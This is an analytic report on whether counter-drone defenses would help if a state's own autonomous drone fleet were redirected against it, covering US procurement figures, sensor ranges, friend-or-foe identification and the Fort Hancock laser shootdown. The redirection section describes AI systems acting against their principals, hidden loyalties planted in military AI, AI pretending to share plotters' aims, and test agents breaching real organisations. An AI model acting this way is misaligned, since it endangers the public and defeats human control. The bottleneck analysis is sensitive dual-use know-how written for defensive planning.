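# Counter-drone defenses against a state's own autonomous fleet

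## What counter-drone defenses are built for, and what changes when the drones are friendly

Counter-drone defense is the equipment and procedures for detecting, identifying and stopping drones. Official papers call it C-UAS, short for counter-unmanned aircraft systems. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, armed forces used small drones almost entirely for surveillance. Since then, both armies there have learned to fly cheap drones packed with explosives into armored vehicles, bunkers and soldiers, according to the US Congressional Budget Office's *Options to Counter Small Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (July 2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Department of Defense Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (2025) opens with a January 2024 drone attack that killed three American service members and injured more than 40 at a base in Jordan.

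Governments buy counter-drone defenses to stop other people's drones. Their armed forces are also building drone fleets, which depend on shared networks and, increasingly, on software that flies the drones without a pilot. Would the same jammers, lasers, interceptors and nets help if part of such a fleet attacked the state that owns it, or the people who live there?

### Which drones the equipment covers

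The Pentagon sorts drones into five groups by takeoff weight, operating altitude and speed. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) traces this scheme to 2007 and 2008. The figures and examples here come from the U.S. Army's *Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS)* (2023), a manual for brigades and smaller units.

| Group | Weight (pounds) | Normal altitude (feet) | Speed (knots) | Examples |
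|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | up to 20 | below 1,200 | under 100 | DJI Mavic, RQ-11 Raven |
| 2 | 21–55 | below 3,500 | 101–250 | ScanEagle |
| 3 | 56–1,320 | below 18,000 | 101–250 | Shahed, RQ-7B Shadow |
| 4 | over 1,320 | below 18,000 | any | MQ-1C Gray Eagle |
| 5 | over 1,320 | above 18,000 | any | MQ-9 Reaper, RQ-4 Global Hawk |

Counter-drone programs deal with Groups 1 to 3 because ordinary antiaircraft systems can already handle Groups 4 and 5, which are large, fly fairly high and mostly need runways. One person can launch a small drone from a field. Small drones also reflect little radar energy, fly low and slowly, hover, and are easy to mistake for birds or swaying trees.

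The upper size limit for counter-drone defense is unclear. The Congressional Research Service notes that "small" means up to 1,320 pounds in counter-drone policy but only up to 55 pounds elsewhere in Pentagon usage. The Congressional Budget Office considers only aircraft under 600 pounds, while the U.S. Army counts all of Group 3 among the drones that ordinary air defense can counter effectively. The Shahed, a one-way attack drone that destroys itself when it strikes its target, falls in the overlap between counter-drone defense and ordinary air defense. The Reaper falls outside it. If someone redirected a squadron of Reapers, fighter aircraft and missile batteries would have to stop them, and the equipment described below would hardly matter.

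### From detection to defeat

The U.S. Army's 2023 manual breaks the defender's work into four steps: detect, identify, decide and engage. The Army issued a new edition in May 2025, according to Soldier Systems Daily's *US Army Publishes ATP 3-01.81, Counter-Unmanned Aircraft System (C-UAS) Operations*, so procedural details may have changed.

Detection relies on several sensors because each has a weakness. The Congressional Budget Office puts radar range at about 6 miles, receivers that pick up a drone's radio link at about 2.5 miles, and cameras at 2 miles or less. Microphones also work, but city noise interferes with them. These distances leave little time to respond. A drone flying at 100 knots, the top speed for Group 1, covers 6 miles in just over three minutes. From 1.5 miles out, roughly where a fixed jammer begins to work, it reaches its target in less than 50 seconds.

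Next the defender has to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones. Any method of doing this is called identification friend or foe. The Army distinguishes two kinds. Procedural identification relies on an aircraft's location, altitude and heading, and the time of its flight. Positive identification relies on its appearance, its emissions or an electronic reply. The Army prefers positive identification but generally uses a mix of both. Many friendly drones carry no electronic identification equipment, and both sides may fly the same model.

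The decision to fire then depends on a standing order. Under "weapons free", the loosest setting, crews may engage any drone they have not positively identified as friendly. Under "weapons tight" they may engage only drones identified as hostile, and under "weapons hold" they may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above. So even under "weapons free", crews may not engage a drone labeled friendly unless it attacks them or somebody with authority changes the label.

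The last step is defeat, which need not mean shooting. According to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New JIATF 401 Handbook Reframes Counter-Drone Defense Around Five First Principles*, the handbook that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force released in July 2026 treats physical destruction as a last resort, because a defender can often keep a drone from achieving its purpose without bringing it down.

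- Jamming drowns a radio link or a satellite-navigation signal in noise. A drone that loses its control link will usually hover, fly home or go to a preset point, but jamming that link does nothing to a drone that flies without one.
- Directed energy means weapons that damage a target with a laser beam or high-power microwaves. Lasers attack the airframe and microwaves the electronics, and the Congressional Budget Office regards both as still in development in the United States.
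- Interceptor drones destroy or catch other drones in flight, and small guided missiles do the same work with an explosive warhead. They have the longest reach of any family, about as far as the radar, but a battery can fire only what it has in store.
- Guns range from shotguns to vehicle-mounted cannon. They need precise aim against so small a target, and every round that misses comes down somewhere.
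- Passive protection covers nets, shelters, dispersal, concealment and decoys, which work without firing at the drone. A mesh or rigid cover over a hangar costs less than $400,000, but a coordinated swarm can breach it.

Sensors, weapons and drones share data and receive orders through a command-and-control network, which consists of software and communication links. Without it, the defender's devices operate separately, and some may be pursuing the same target.

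### What the designers assume

None of these official papers sets out its assumptions in a list, but they are not hard to read off the plans.

First, counter-drone defenses are built for an attacker who comes from outside. Joint Interagency Task Force 401 (2026) describes its handbook as a guide to protecting against "illicit drones" and to the ways adversaries use them. The Department of War's *Fact Sheet* on homeland policy, which accompanied new guidance from December 2025, declares the department's airspace off limits. The Congressional Budget Office's defense of a model base five miles on a side also faces outward, with radars and interceptors at the corners and jammers along the perimeter, so that interceptors can meet a drone well outside the fence. A drone that takes off from a hangar inside the fence never crosses the distance that gives defenders their warning time.

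Planners know that an enemy may launch drones from close by. The handbook includes an account modeled on Operation Spider's Web, in which Ukraine smuggled drones into Russia in trucks and launched them from hidden compartments to strike bomber bases. But those drones belonged to an enemy, and no Russian headquarters listed them as friendly aircraft.

Second, the defenses are built for attacking drones that are not on the defender's network. American divisions and brigades send the airspace plan and the current air picture down through their command systems, and units without access rely on whoever has it. The trend is toward more sharing. The task force has bought a license for a common counter-drone command system across the whole force, according to Air University's *Joint Interagency Task Force Marks 6 Months With Accelerated Delivery*. Sharing plainly helps against an outside attacker,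 but it may be a weakness against drones that belong to the same military, because whoever controls them might see the defenders' air picture or supply part of it. How much the defenders and the drone fleet share depends on what each country has bought.

Third, the attack is limited in size and falls on a few sites. The Congressional Budget Office explicitly treats each site as independent and the threat as local, so its cost estimate rises in proportion to the number of bases, from $74 million for one to $7.4 billion for a hundred. At that rate, equipping all 824 installations in the federal database would cost about $61 billion. The money for one base buys 4 radars, 12 radio detection and jamming systems, 4 interceptor systems, 16 handheld jammers and the network to connect them. The office warns that a large enough attack could still cause saturation, meaning that more drones arrive than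 the defense can engage in the time available.

The straight-line estimate also leaves out the help that a base under attack can get from its neighbors. They can't send that help if every base is attacked in the same hour, so the hundredth site is worth less than the first. The estimate also excludes towns, ministries and power stations. United States law is similarly narrow. The Congressional Research Service reported in March 2025 that the military's special authority to act against drones at home covered listed facilities tied to particular missions, including nuclear deterrence and the protection of the President. The guidance of December 2025 gave commanders more discretion over military airspace, but that is much less than a duty to defend a city.

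### How a fleet could be redirected

A redirected fleet consists of a military's own drones carrying out attacks that their lawful command did not order. The cause can vary, and it matters for defense because it affects who is left to fight back.

An AI system could act against its principals, the people and institutions it is supposed to serve. The system might fly the drones, plan their missions or write their software. Then there may be nobody to arrest or bargain with, and no plot among officers for a colleague to report.

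A small group with illegitimate control poses a different problem because its members hold valid credentials, or the offices that go with them, so their orders arrive through the proper channels and look genuine. For example, a head of state who commands the armed forces by law could send drones to close the legislature. That still counts as redirection, since holding the office does not make every order lawful. Attackers are also most likely to command the air defenders in this case.

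An outside intruder, such as a foreign intelligence service, starts without credentials or an official position and has to break in. The intruder will probably take control of only some of the drones unless they share a flaw. The lawful command remains in place and has every reason to shoot down the hijacked drones, so this is the most favorable case for counter-drone defense.

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest argument that any of this could bring down a government. It argues that a coup today needs soldiers who will go along with it, and that in mature democracies they rarely do, partly because they expect their comrades to stay loyal too. Robots and drones that fully replace soldiers would remove that check. The paper describes three ways of seizing such forces once a military has deployed them. Designers could build them to obey one person. Someone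 could plant a secret loyalty in the AI, perhaps several generations of software before the military buys it. Or an attacker with far better hacking tools than anyone else could break into many systems at once, disabling some and commanding the rest. This last route would be easier if a single AI developer had designed most of the systems and reused the same software.

The causes can also overlap. In one of the paper's scenarios, the intruder is the President, who uses restricted hacking tools to take over his own army. Davidson and colleagues also raise the possibility that conspirators stage a coup with AI systems that only pretend to share their aims, and later lose power to those systems.

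They then argue that a usurper would not need the whole military, which is the point most relevant to counter-drone defense. Sixty troops deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten soldiers carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Small forces could win because the rest of the army did not step in, whether from fear of bloodshed, confusion about what was happening or a belief that the outcome was already settled.

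The historical evidence may not carry over fully to drones. The cases come from countries with small armies, so their numbers are a poor guide to a large state. The mechanism is more persuasive than the numbers, but it works better for some causes than for others. Other units have a reason to wait and see when a general claims the presidency, but not when a fleet is killing people on behalf of nobody in particular. However, an attacker who has disabled those units' equipment may not need their consent. The argument also applies only if AI surpasses top human experts and autonomous forces are in wide use. In April 2025, the authors wrote that military systems were not yet autonomous or widespread enough for hacking to enable a coup.

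Events in 2026 showed, more narrowly, that AI agents will enter real computer systems without authorization. In July, agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. That month, Anthropic also disclosed that its models had breached three real organizations during misconfigured tests (Anadolu Agency, *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*, July 2026).

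None of these incidents involved weapons. They are evidence that AI agents can break out of a test and into the systems of real organizations, but not that an agent could get into a military drone network or would try to hurt anyone if it did.

### What would count as helping

If drones have been redirected, whether counter-drone defenses would help depends on how many there are and on what counts as help. Three illustrative sizes are 500 drones (small), 10,000 (regional) and 100,000 (national).

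The most demanding meaning is stopping the attack, so that too few drones arrive to achieve its purpose, such as killing a cabinet or shutting down a capital. This doesn't require stopping every drone, because some, called leakers, will nearly always get through every layer of active defense.

Limiting the attack is a lower standard. Much of the attack still succeeds, but fewer people die, and enough of the government, the power supply and the loyal forces survives for the state to recover. A defense that protects forty sites and no others could meet this standard while leaving most of the population exposed.

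Delaying an attack is the lowest standard for a defense and perhaps the one that defenses meet most often. Drones run out of fuel or battery, and those that are not one-way have to land and rearm. A delay of a few hours could be decisive if loyal people use it to cut the fleet's links, keep landed drones on the ground or move civilians under cover. If nobody loyal can do those things, the delay only postpones the damage.

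## Estimating how many drones could be launched, and how far they reach

We can estimate the size of a redirected fleet by taking the number of drones a military owns and subtracting those that nobody could launch on the day. This is easiest for the United States, because the Pentagon publishes orders and deliveries for the Drone Dominance Program, its main effort to buy small attack drones. But the published totals are inconsistent, and none is a count of drones that are ready to fly.

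### What the United States has ordered and received

The program buys one-way attack drones in Group 1, the lightest class. They are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot steers using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. The program has four phases. In each, military operators fly competing drones in a trial called a Gauntlet, and the companies that score best receive orders. *War Department asks industry to make more than 300K drones, quickly, cheaply* (Lopez, 2025) describes the original plan. Twelve companies would build 30,000 drones in the first phase at $5,000 each. By the last phase, five companies would build 150,000 drones at $2,300 each. In all, $1 billion would buy about 340,000 drones over two years.

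The Department of War's *Drone Dominance Program Receives First Order, Gauntlet II Gets Underway* (2026) quotes Travis Metz, who has managed the program, as saying it ordered 30,000 drones in the first phase, but the program's website lists fewer. In June, Breaking Defense's *Under 'Drone Dominance' push, Pentagon begins receiving small drones* (2026) reported that the website showed only 20,000, from 10 of the 11 winning companies. By August 25 the website listed 22,320, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *Component Shortages Slow FPV Deliveries From Drone Dominance Gauntlet 1 Winners* (2026). The website is the better guide because it lists orders by company.

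The missing contract for Napatree, the third-placed company, can't explain the whole gap, although Tech Times (2026) says it does. No single order was anywhere near 10,000. Inside Unmanned Systems' *Drone Dominance Gauntlet Names 11 FPV Winners* puts the largest at up to 2,500 drones and the eleventh at 1,500. If the orders fell evenly between those two, all eleven would total 22,000. The 30,000 looks like a planning figure, $150 million divided by $5,000 per drone, that officials kept quoting after smaller orders had gone out.

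Deliveries are further behind. The companies were supposed to finish within four and a half months, but after more than five they had delivered 13,440 drones, or 60 percent of the order, and only three companies had finished. The likely cause, according to Inside Unmanned Systems, is a shortage of motors, batteries, chips and other parts, since the law stops the American military from buying cheap Chinese ones. Some of the delivered drones were also not in service. The website marked every drone delivered by three of the companies as pending inspection.

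Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon unveils top performers in latest ‘Gauntlet’ for Drone Dominance Program* that the Pentagon plans to buy about 60,000 drones for the second phase. Together with the August orders, that would bring the total to about 82,000.

Targets for the whole program range from over 200,000 to over 300,000 drones. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon unveils Drone Dominance Program with ‘Gauntlets’* (2025) reported more than 200,000 by 2027. West and Metz told the Senate in *The American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026) that they intended to pass 200,000 by January 2028. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Armed Services Committee's *To Receive Testimony on the American Small Drone Industrial Base* (2026), Senator Roger Wicker said he expected 300,000 "by next year." *Drone Dominance Program*, a summary by the government technology reseller Carahsoft, gives about 200,000 for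 2027 and 300,000 for 2028.

These figures mostly fit a single plan. If the first, second and fourth phases were to bring 30,000, 60,000 and 150,000 drones, the original total of 340,000 leaves 100,000 for the third. The lower target then roughly matches the running total after three phases (190,000), and the higher one the total after all four (340,000). The dates are less convincing. Harper reports that the third Gauntlet will start about six months after the second, and the fourth about six months after the third ends. That puts the last trial in the second half of 2027 at the earliest, and many of the resulting drones would arrive in 2028.

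Even a correct total of orders would differ from the size of the fleet. Units use up one-way drones in training and combat, while the program's totals leave out drones that the military buys elsewhere, such as the attack drones and interceptors covered by a $500 million contract that the Pentagon's counter-drone task force gave to Perennial Autonomy. A reasonable estimate of the American stock of FPV drones in late 2026 is in the low tens of thousands.

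### Longer-range drones and boats

The main American long-range model is the Low-cost Uncrewed Combat Attack System (LUCAS), a copy of Iran's Shahed that can fly hundreds of miles. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon selects Shield AI to plug swarm software into LUCAS drone* (2026) reported that the military had at first built only dozens, each costing in the low to middle tens of thousands of dollars. After American forces used the drone against Iran, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Plans to Mass Produce Attack Drone Used in Iran War* (March 2026) reported plans for mass production.

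Most of the systems counted in Seapower Magazine's *DRPM-UxS Delivers Over 25,000 Autonomous and C-UAS Systems to CENTCOM AOR* (2026) cannot be added to an estimate of U.S. attack drones in the Middle East, because more than 24,000 of them were counter-drone systems (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The rest were just over 1,300 one-way attack drones and just over 100 uncrewed surface and underwater vessels. American forces have presumably fired some of the drones already.

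This part of the fleet could grow quickly if Congress approves the funding. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports a $54.6 billion request for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, the office in charge of larger one-way attack drones and small uncrewed boats. Its budget the year before was $225.9 million. At $50,000 each, less than a tenth of the new request would pay for 100,000 LUCAS drones. It is unclear whether anyone could build them that quickly, since a much smaller order of much simpler drones has taken so long.

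### Ukraine, Russia and China

Inside Unmanned Systems reports that Ukraine and Russia now build "many millions" of FPV drones a year, largely from Chinese parts. A country that made three million a year would make 100,000 about every twelve days. Russia also mass-produces the Geran, its version of the Shahed. FlightGlobal reports that one factory, at Yelabuga, makes up to 5,500 a month. At that rate, the factory would make 10,000 in a little under two months.

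However, annual production overstates how many drones either country could use against itself. Both armies use up drones about as fast as they arrive, so the stock at any time is much smaller than a year's output. Most of the small drones are also with soldiers at the front, hundreds of miles from Moscow or Kyiv. Russia's Gerans matter more here because they can reach Moscow from almost any launch site in western Russia.

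The public figures for China describe its industry, not its armed forces. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* says only that adversaries "collectively produce millions of unmanned systems each year". Senator Wicker told the March hearing that China had captured more than 90 percent of the world's non-military market for small drones. A country with that industry could surely build a fleet of hundreds of thousands. It is unknown how many armed drones China has now, or how many of those could fly without a pilot, so any estimate should be a wide range.

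### From inventory to launchable force

Before a small attack drone can hurt anyone, it must be unpacked and in working order, with a charged battery and a warhead. Someone has to fit the warhead, set the drone out and launch it, and a pilot usually has to fly it.

The scarcest of these sets the limit. For a single base, over a given period:

*L = min(D, W, B, P × F)*

Here *L* is the number of drones the base can launch, *D* the number in working order, *W* the number of warheads, *B* the number of charged batteries, *P* the number of pilots who will take part and *F* the number of flights each pilot can make. The calculation has to be done separately for each base, because a spare warhead in Texas can't arm a drone in Virginia.

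A hypothetical base has 2,000 FPV drones, of which 1,500 are unpacked and working. It also has 1,000 warheads, 300 charged batteries and 200 pilots, each of whom can fly four drones in an hour. With no preparation, the base can launch 300 drones in an hour, because the batteries run out first. If someone charges all the batteries overnight, the pilots become the limit, and the base can launch 800. If half the pilots then refuse, it can launch 400. The base can therefore launch 15 to 40 percent of its drones, depending mainly on how much time the attackers have to prepare and how many people will work for them.

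Real stocks have gaps at each of these steps. Warheads are the clearest example, because the Pentagon buys them separately. In June 2026, when the first drones were arriving, it had only just named five companies that might supply warheads for Group 1 drones. Tech Times reports that the second phase caps the price at $4,500 for a long-range drone and $3,500 for a close-quarters one, with munitions priced separately at $3,250. At that price, a warhead for each of the 60,000 drones would add $195 million. Until the warheads reach the same bases as the drones, much of the fleet is useful only for training or surveillance.

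Pilots may be easier to find than warheads. Operators in the first Gauntlet had two hours' training on each drone, and the Pentagon wants to equip every squad with drones. If it succeeds, thousands of soldiers will be able to fly one, though two hours of training may not be enough for them to hit targets reliably.

The number of drones in a fleet understates how many attacks it can make if the drones are reusable. In November 2026 the program tested reusable "bomber" drones from eight suppliers, according to Shephard's *Pentagon’s bomber UAV trials test how fast industry can respond* (2026). A drone that drops its bomb and flies home can attack again with a fresh battery, so a fleet of 500 might make 1,000 attacks or more in a day.

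### How range limits the choice of targets

The range of small drones is improving. In the first Gauntlet, only 24 percent of the drones reached 10 kilometers (6 miles), according to officials quoted by Harper. In the second, all 11 models that flew the long-distance test reached 15 kilometers (9 miles). The area a drone can reach grows with the square of its range, so going from 10 to 15 kilometers more than doubles that area.

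A drone with a range of 15 kilometers can reach any target within an area of about 700 square kilometers around its launch point. That is four times the area of the District of Columbia, so a single well-placed depot would put a whole capital within reach. A depot elsewhere would threaten only the area around it. Drones at Fort Bragg in North Carolina could strike nearby Fayetteville, but not Washington, which is more than 400 kilometers away, unless someone first moved them closer by truck. Ukraine did this in Operation Spider's Web, but it needed drivers, vehicles and a long period of secret preparation.

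Location matters far less for long-range drones. One that flies 500 kilometers, a modest range for the Shahed type, can reach about 1,100 times the area of one that flies 15 kilometers. A thousand LUCAS drones may therefore threaten more of a country's government than ten thousand FPV drones stored in infantry barracks. For any one target, a better estimate counts the FPV drones stored within 15 kilometers and the long-range drones within several hundred, rather than the national total of FPV drones.

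### Why most small drones cannot be redirected at once

A serious objection to the whole scenario is that most small drones armies buy today sit in boxes, without warheads or charged batteries, until a soldier unpacks, arms and flies them. An AI system or an intruder who broke into every military computer in the country would still have nobody to do this, so *P* in the formula above would be zero and no drones would be launched.

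The objection is strong, and for American FPV drones in 2026 it nearly rules out an attack by an intruder or an AI system acting without human help. The first-phase drones came from 11 companies, so an intruder would probably also need to break into several designs. And because the pilot sees the target through the camera, a soldier ordered to hit an enemy truck can turn away if the goggles show a parliament building. Davidson and colleagues regard the need for soldiers' cooperation as the main check on coups today, and a drone that needs a pilot keeps some of that check.

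False orders could overcome part of the objection that an attack would need many willing pilots, because pilots might believe that a building in their own city held terrorists. The objection is also weaker against a small group with illegitimate control whose members already command other people. If each pilot launched four drones an hour, 125 pilots could launch 500. Those pilots would number about as many as an infantry company, and the plotters could choose people they trusted.

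The objection does not apply well to long-range drones. A Shahed-type drone has no pilot who might have second thoughts. It normally flies a route loaded before launch, and whoever writes that route chooses the target. A crew still has to put the drone on a launcher, but they need not know where it is going.

Three developments would weaken the objection for small drones too. The simplest is the automated launch box, a container that keeps drones charged and armed and releases them on command. These boxes are attractive for border or base defense because they need few people and react in seconds. They also remove most of the steps that now hold back a redirected fleet. If the base in the example kept 1,000 of its drones armed in launch boxes, and they needed no pilots, it could launch them all at once without preparation. A standard warhead would help fill such boxes. Tech Times describes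 a Northrop Grumman design that combines the fuze, warhead and connection in one module so that troops can arm large numbers of drones quickly.

Onboard target recognition would let a drone find and strike its target without a pilot watching. The Pentagon describes the 200,000 drones it wants as "artificial intelligence-enabled", which can mean either that software keeps a drone on a target the pilot has picked or that software picks the target. West and Metz told the Senate that later phases would test drones against defenders who block their communications and navigation, and would favor features that reduce the operator's mental load. The easiest way for companies to meet both demands is to have the drone do more of the flying and, eventually, more of the choosing of targets.

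A plot would need fewer people if one operator could control many drones. If one person can command 50 drones at a time, 200 people can do the work of 10,000 pilots. Shield AI claims that its Hivemind software will let groups of LUCAS drones "sense, decide, and act independently, without human intervention" while a single operator commands the swarm. DefenseScoop reported in May 2026 that the Pentagon had selected the software and that the company planned a demonstration for the fall. Shield AI was describing its own product before that test, so its claim is evidence of what the Pentagon wants to buy, not of what American units can do.

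The protection from having many designs will probably shrink as well. West and Metz expect the number of companies with orders to fall from 12 in the first phase to between three and five in the last and largest phase. If five companies supplied 150,000 drones, an average design would account for 30,000. A flaw in one company's software, or in an autopilot that several companies share, would expose far more drones at once than it could today.

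### The small, regional and national cases

The three cases used from here on are illustrative, not forecasts or threats published by any government. In each case, all the drones launch within one hour, since a slower attack would give defenders time to reload and the public time to take cover. The table shows how many human pilots each case would need at four flights an hour, and how large a stock of drones it would need if bases could launch 15 to 40 percent of their drones, as in the example.

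| Case | Drones | Targets | Pilots needed | Stock needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 500 | one government district or large base | 125 | 1,250 to 3,300 |
| Regional | 10,000 | about 50 sites in one region | 2,500 | 25,000 to 67,000 |
| National | 100,000 | about 1,000 sites across the country | 25,000 | 250,000 to 670,000 |

In the small case, the drones launch from one depot, or a few launch boxes, within reach of the target. This needs no new technology. The United States had received enough FPV drones for it by the summer of 2026, and the attack would mainly require warheads and either a company of willing pilots or a way to fly the drones without them. An attack with 500 LUCAS drones would not need a nearby depot.

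The regional case assumes that the second phase of Drone Dominance is delivered more or less in full, with warheads, and that an unusually large share of the drones is in one part of the country. Someone would probably warn the government if 2,500 pilots were asked to join a plot, so this case also assumes either that most of them believe their orders are lawful or that software has replaced many of them. For the United States, this case would apply in about 2027 or 2028. Russia and Ukraine already have enough drones, though most are in the wrong place.

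The national case assumes a fleet of several hundred thousand drones spread across the country, with most of the drones near targets armed and ready in launch boxes. It also assumes that the drones can find targets without pilots, and that a shared network or a shared flaw lets one attacker command them all. No public evidence suggests that the United States is close to this. The Drone Dominance plan would supply the drones by about 2028, but it doesn't require the military to keep them armed at home. A government that never did so would not face the national case, even if it owned 300,000 drones.

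A given target can face fewer drones in a larger case. If the 100,000 drones in the national case are spread evenly over 1,000 sites, each site faces 100, while the small case sends 500 to one place. The attacker can also divide the 100,000 unevenly, sending 5,000 to the capital and a handful to each provincial town.

### What counter-drone equipment does not address

All three cases count only flying drones in Groups 1 to 3, but other machines could also be redirected. Stopping the pilotless jet fighters now in development will require ordinary air defense, as with the Reaper and other large drones. These jets are expected to cost tens of millions of dollars each, according to Arms Control Today's *Pentagon Pursues ‘High-Low’ Approach to Drone Procurement*. There will therefore be few of them, but each can carry far more than an FPV drone.

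At sea, the Pentagon is developing an uncrewed, missile-armed warship up to 200 feet long, for which it sought $1.1 billion in its 2026 budget. According to Arms Control Today, production of combat-ready vessels may be several years away. Small uncrewed boats are already in service. Jammers might cut a boat's radio link, but interceptor drones built to catch aerial drones are of little use against a boat full of explosives. Stopping one requires harbor barriers, guns and warships. Air-defense radars cannot track underwater vessels.

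A defense plan that counts only drones in the air will leave out ground robots, which can carry guns or explosives along a road and through a doorway. They move below the coverage of radar that searches the sky, and nets over a building do not block its entrance. To stop them, a government would depend on walls, gates and soldiers with anti-tank weapons.

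## Testing whether defenders would recognize friendly drones as a threat in time

A redirected drone is as easy to detect as an enemy drone of the same model, because it reflects the same radar energy and makes the same noise. But the crew watching the screen must also conclude that the drone is attacking them, even though it passes every usual test for a friendly drone.

### How sensors find small drones

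The table gives the Congressional Budget Office's detection ranges and the time a drone flying at 100 miles an hour would take to cover each one.

| Sensor | What it picks up | Range (miles) | Time at 100 mph (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radar | radio energy reflected off the drone | about 6 | 216 |
| Radio receiver | the link between drone and operator | up to 2.5 | 90 |
| Visible-light camera | light reflected off the drone | up to 2 | 72 |
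| Thermal camera | the drone's heat | up to 1.3 | 47 |

Radar gives the longest warning, at least 6 miles by the office's estimate. Counter-drone radars are tuned to find small objects and follow their erratic flight, whereas radars for tracking rockets and artillery shells are designed for regular paths. The radar has to detect a drone several times in a row to produce a track that a weapon can use, and a drone that hovers and then darts away is hard to track.

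Radar also needs a clear line of sight, which buildings often block in a city. Suppose a radar stands 30 feet above the ground, with a 100-foot building 1,500 feet away. A drone approaching from behind the building at a height of 200 feet stays hidden until it is about 3,600 feet from the radar. At 60 miles an hour, it would reach the radar about 41 seconds later. Putting the radar on a roof would help, as the Congressional Budget Office suggests, but a city has so many buildings that it would need many radars.

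Trees and buildings weaken a radio receiver's reception but don't block it, and other transmitters nearby shorten its range. Drones that follow a preloaded route or are controlled through a fiber-optic cable have no radio link to detect. Receivers may therefore miss many long-range drones.

Cameras can show what kind of drone is approaching, but rain, fog and smoke reduce their range. Ordinary cameras also need light, while thermal cameras work in the dark if the drone's temperature differs enough from the background. Microphones are cheap, but a defender has to link many of them, train the network to pick out drones, and retrain it if the microphones are moved.

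None of this equipment shows who gave the drone its orders. A camera may show the crew that the drone is a model their own army flies, which would normally reassure them.

### How defenders mark a drone as friendly

Military aircraft often identify themselves with a transponder, which answers a query from the defender's equipment with a code. The signal is encrypted and marks the aircraft as a friend on the defender's radar display, and the codes have to be up to date (Asia Times, 2026). Some weapons have similar checks built in. According to New Lines Magazine, the software in the Patriot, an American air-defense missile, is meant to recognize U.S. and allied aircraft and not target them.

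A small drone can carry a simpler device, such as a Bluetooth beacon, to mark it as friendly. Defense One (2020) reported on an Army test at Fort Sill, Oklahoma, in which a drone with a beacon flew among several others that played the enemy. Soldiers in an armored vehicle shot down the "enemy" drones and spared the one with the beacon. This account comes from the head of the company that made the system, so it is weak evidence that beacons are reliable.

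The operator can also give defenders a flight plan showing when and where a drone will fly. Defenders can keep a list of known drones, with serial numbers or radio signatures. Or drones can share their positions over the command-and-control network, so that each appears as a friendly symbol on the defenders' screens.

These tests establish that a drone belongs to the military, not that its lawful command ordered the flight, so a redirected drone can pass all of them. Its transponder still holds the current codes, its serial number is still on the list, and it may report its position accurately until it hits its target. Checking the flight plan is more promising because it can reveal when a drone leaves its planned route. But anyone who controls the planning software can file a plan that passes over the target, or announce an exercise to explain why 500 drones are taking off.

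Whether the drones' flights are announced depends on who or what redirected them. An intruder who has taken over some drones but not the planning system may be unable to file a false plan, so those drones would fly unannounced. A group of senior officers can have the flights announced through the usual channels, and an AI system that already plans the missions would not need to forge a plan.

Loyal commanders could respond by canceling the identification codes and issuing new ones. The redirected drones would then give the wrong reply, so defenders would classify them as unknown rather than friendly. Under a "weapons free" order, crews could fire at them, but under "weapons tight" they would first have to identify the drones as hostile. Defenders would also be unable to use the codes to recognize any loyal aircraft that hadn't received the new ones.

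Many small drones now carry no identification equipment. This helps defenders against a redirected fleet, since an FPV drone that takes off unannounced is unknown to them. The advantage may not last, because an army that flies thousands of drones, including interceptors, needs some way to avoid shooting down its own, and whatever it adopts will also protect redirected drones.

### The Fort Hancock shootdown

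In February 2026, an American military crew used the Army's Locust laser, made by AeroVironment, to destroy a U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) drone near Fort Hancock, Texas, on the Mexican border about 50 miles southeast of El Paso. Insurance Journal (2026) reported that CBP's operators had not told the laser unit they were launching, and that the military did not realize whose drone it was. Shepardson (2026), in *Senator seeks US watchdog probe into Texas drone incidents*, dates the shootdown to Wednesday, February 25, while Funk and Toropin (2026), in *Our heads are exploding*, put it on Thursday, the day the news came out.

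In a joint statement, the Pentagon, CBP and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) said the military had acted against a "seemingly threatening" drone in military airspace, far from populated areas and with no commercial aircraft nearby. The FAA, which regulates civilian flying, heard about the laser only after the crew had fired it, and then widened the existing flight restrictions around the town. Democratic lawmakers blamed poor training and coordination. Senator Tammy Duckworth asked the inspectors general of three departments to investigate.

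The agencies had already had a warning about two weeks earlier, when CBP used a laser on loan from the military near El Paso without settling the FAA's safety concerns, and the FAA closed the city's airspace for several hours. Accounts of the laser's target differ. CBS News' *Military laser misfire downs CBP drone in West Texas* reports that the system had recently targeted a party balloon mistaken for a drug cartel's drone. KSL's *Pentagon shoots down government drone in Texas accident, congressional aides say* cites an aide who said CBP had reportedly brought down four suspected cartel drones.

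The Fort Hancock incident shows that a counter-drone weapon works on a government drone. A laser damages an airframe the same way whoever owns it, and no safeguard stopped the crew from firing. But the incident involved only one drone, and AVweb's *Military Downs Customs and Border Protection Drone* notes that officials had not said what type. CBS News' *Drone activity at U.S.-Mexico border drops 75% after U.S. uses laser weapon* gives broader evidence for the weapon itself, reporting that a laser brought down 11 drones in less than two weeks.

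In this case the crew mistook a friendly drone for an attacker, but the danger with a redirected fleet is that a crew will mistake an attacker for a friendly drone. A crew's judgment depends partly on what it expects to see. The Pentagon counts more than 1,000 drone incursions a month along the Mexican border, so a crew there has good reason to suspect an unannounced drone. Next to an army's own drone depot, an unannounced drone is more likely to belong to a soldier who is practicing.

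After the Fort Hancock incident, the three agencies promised more cooperation and communication. The obvious remedy is to show every government drone as friendly on the laser crew's screen. The crew would then destroy fewer of them by mistake, but would also hesitate longer when one attacked, which could make a redirected fleet harder to stop.

### When air defenses fire on their own side

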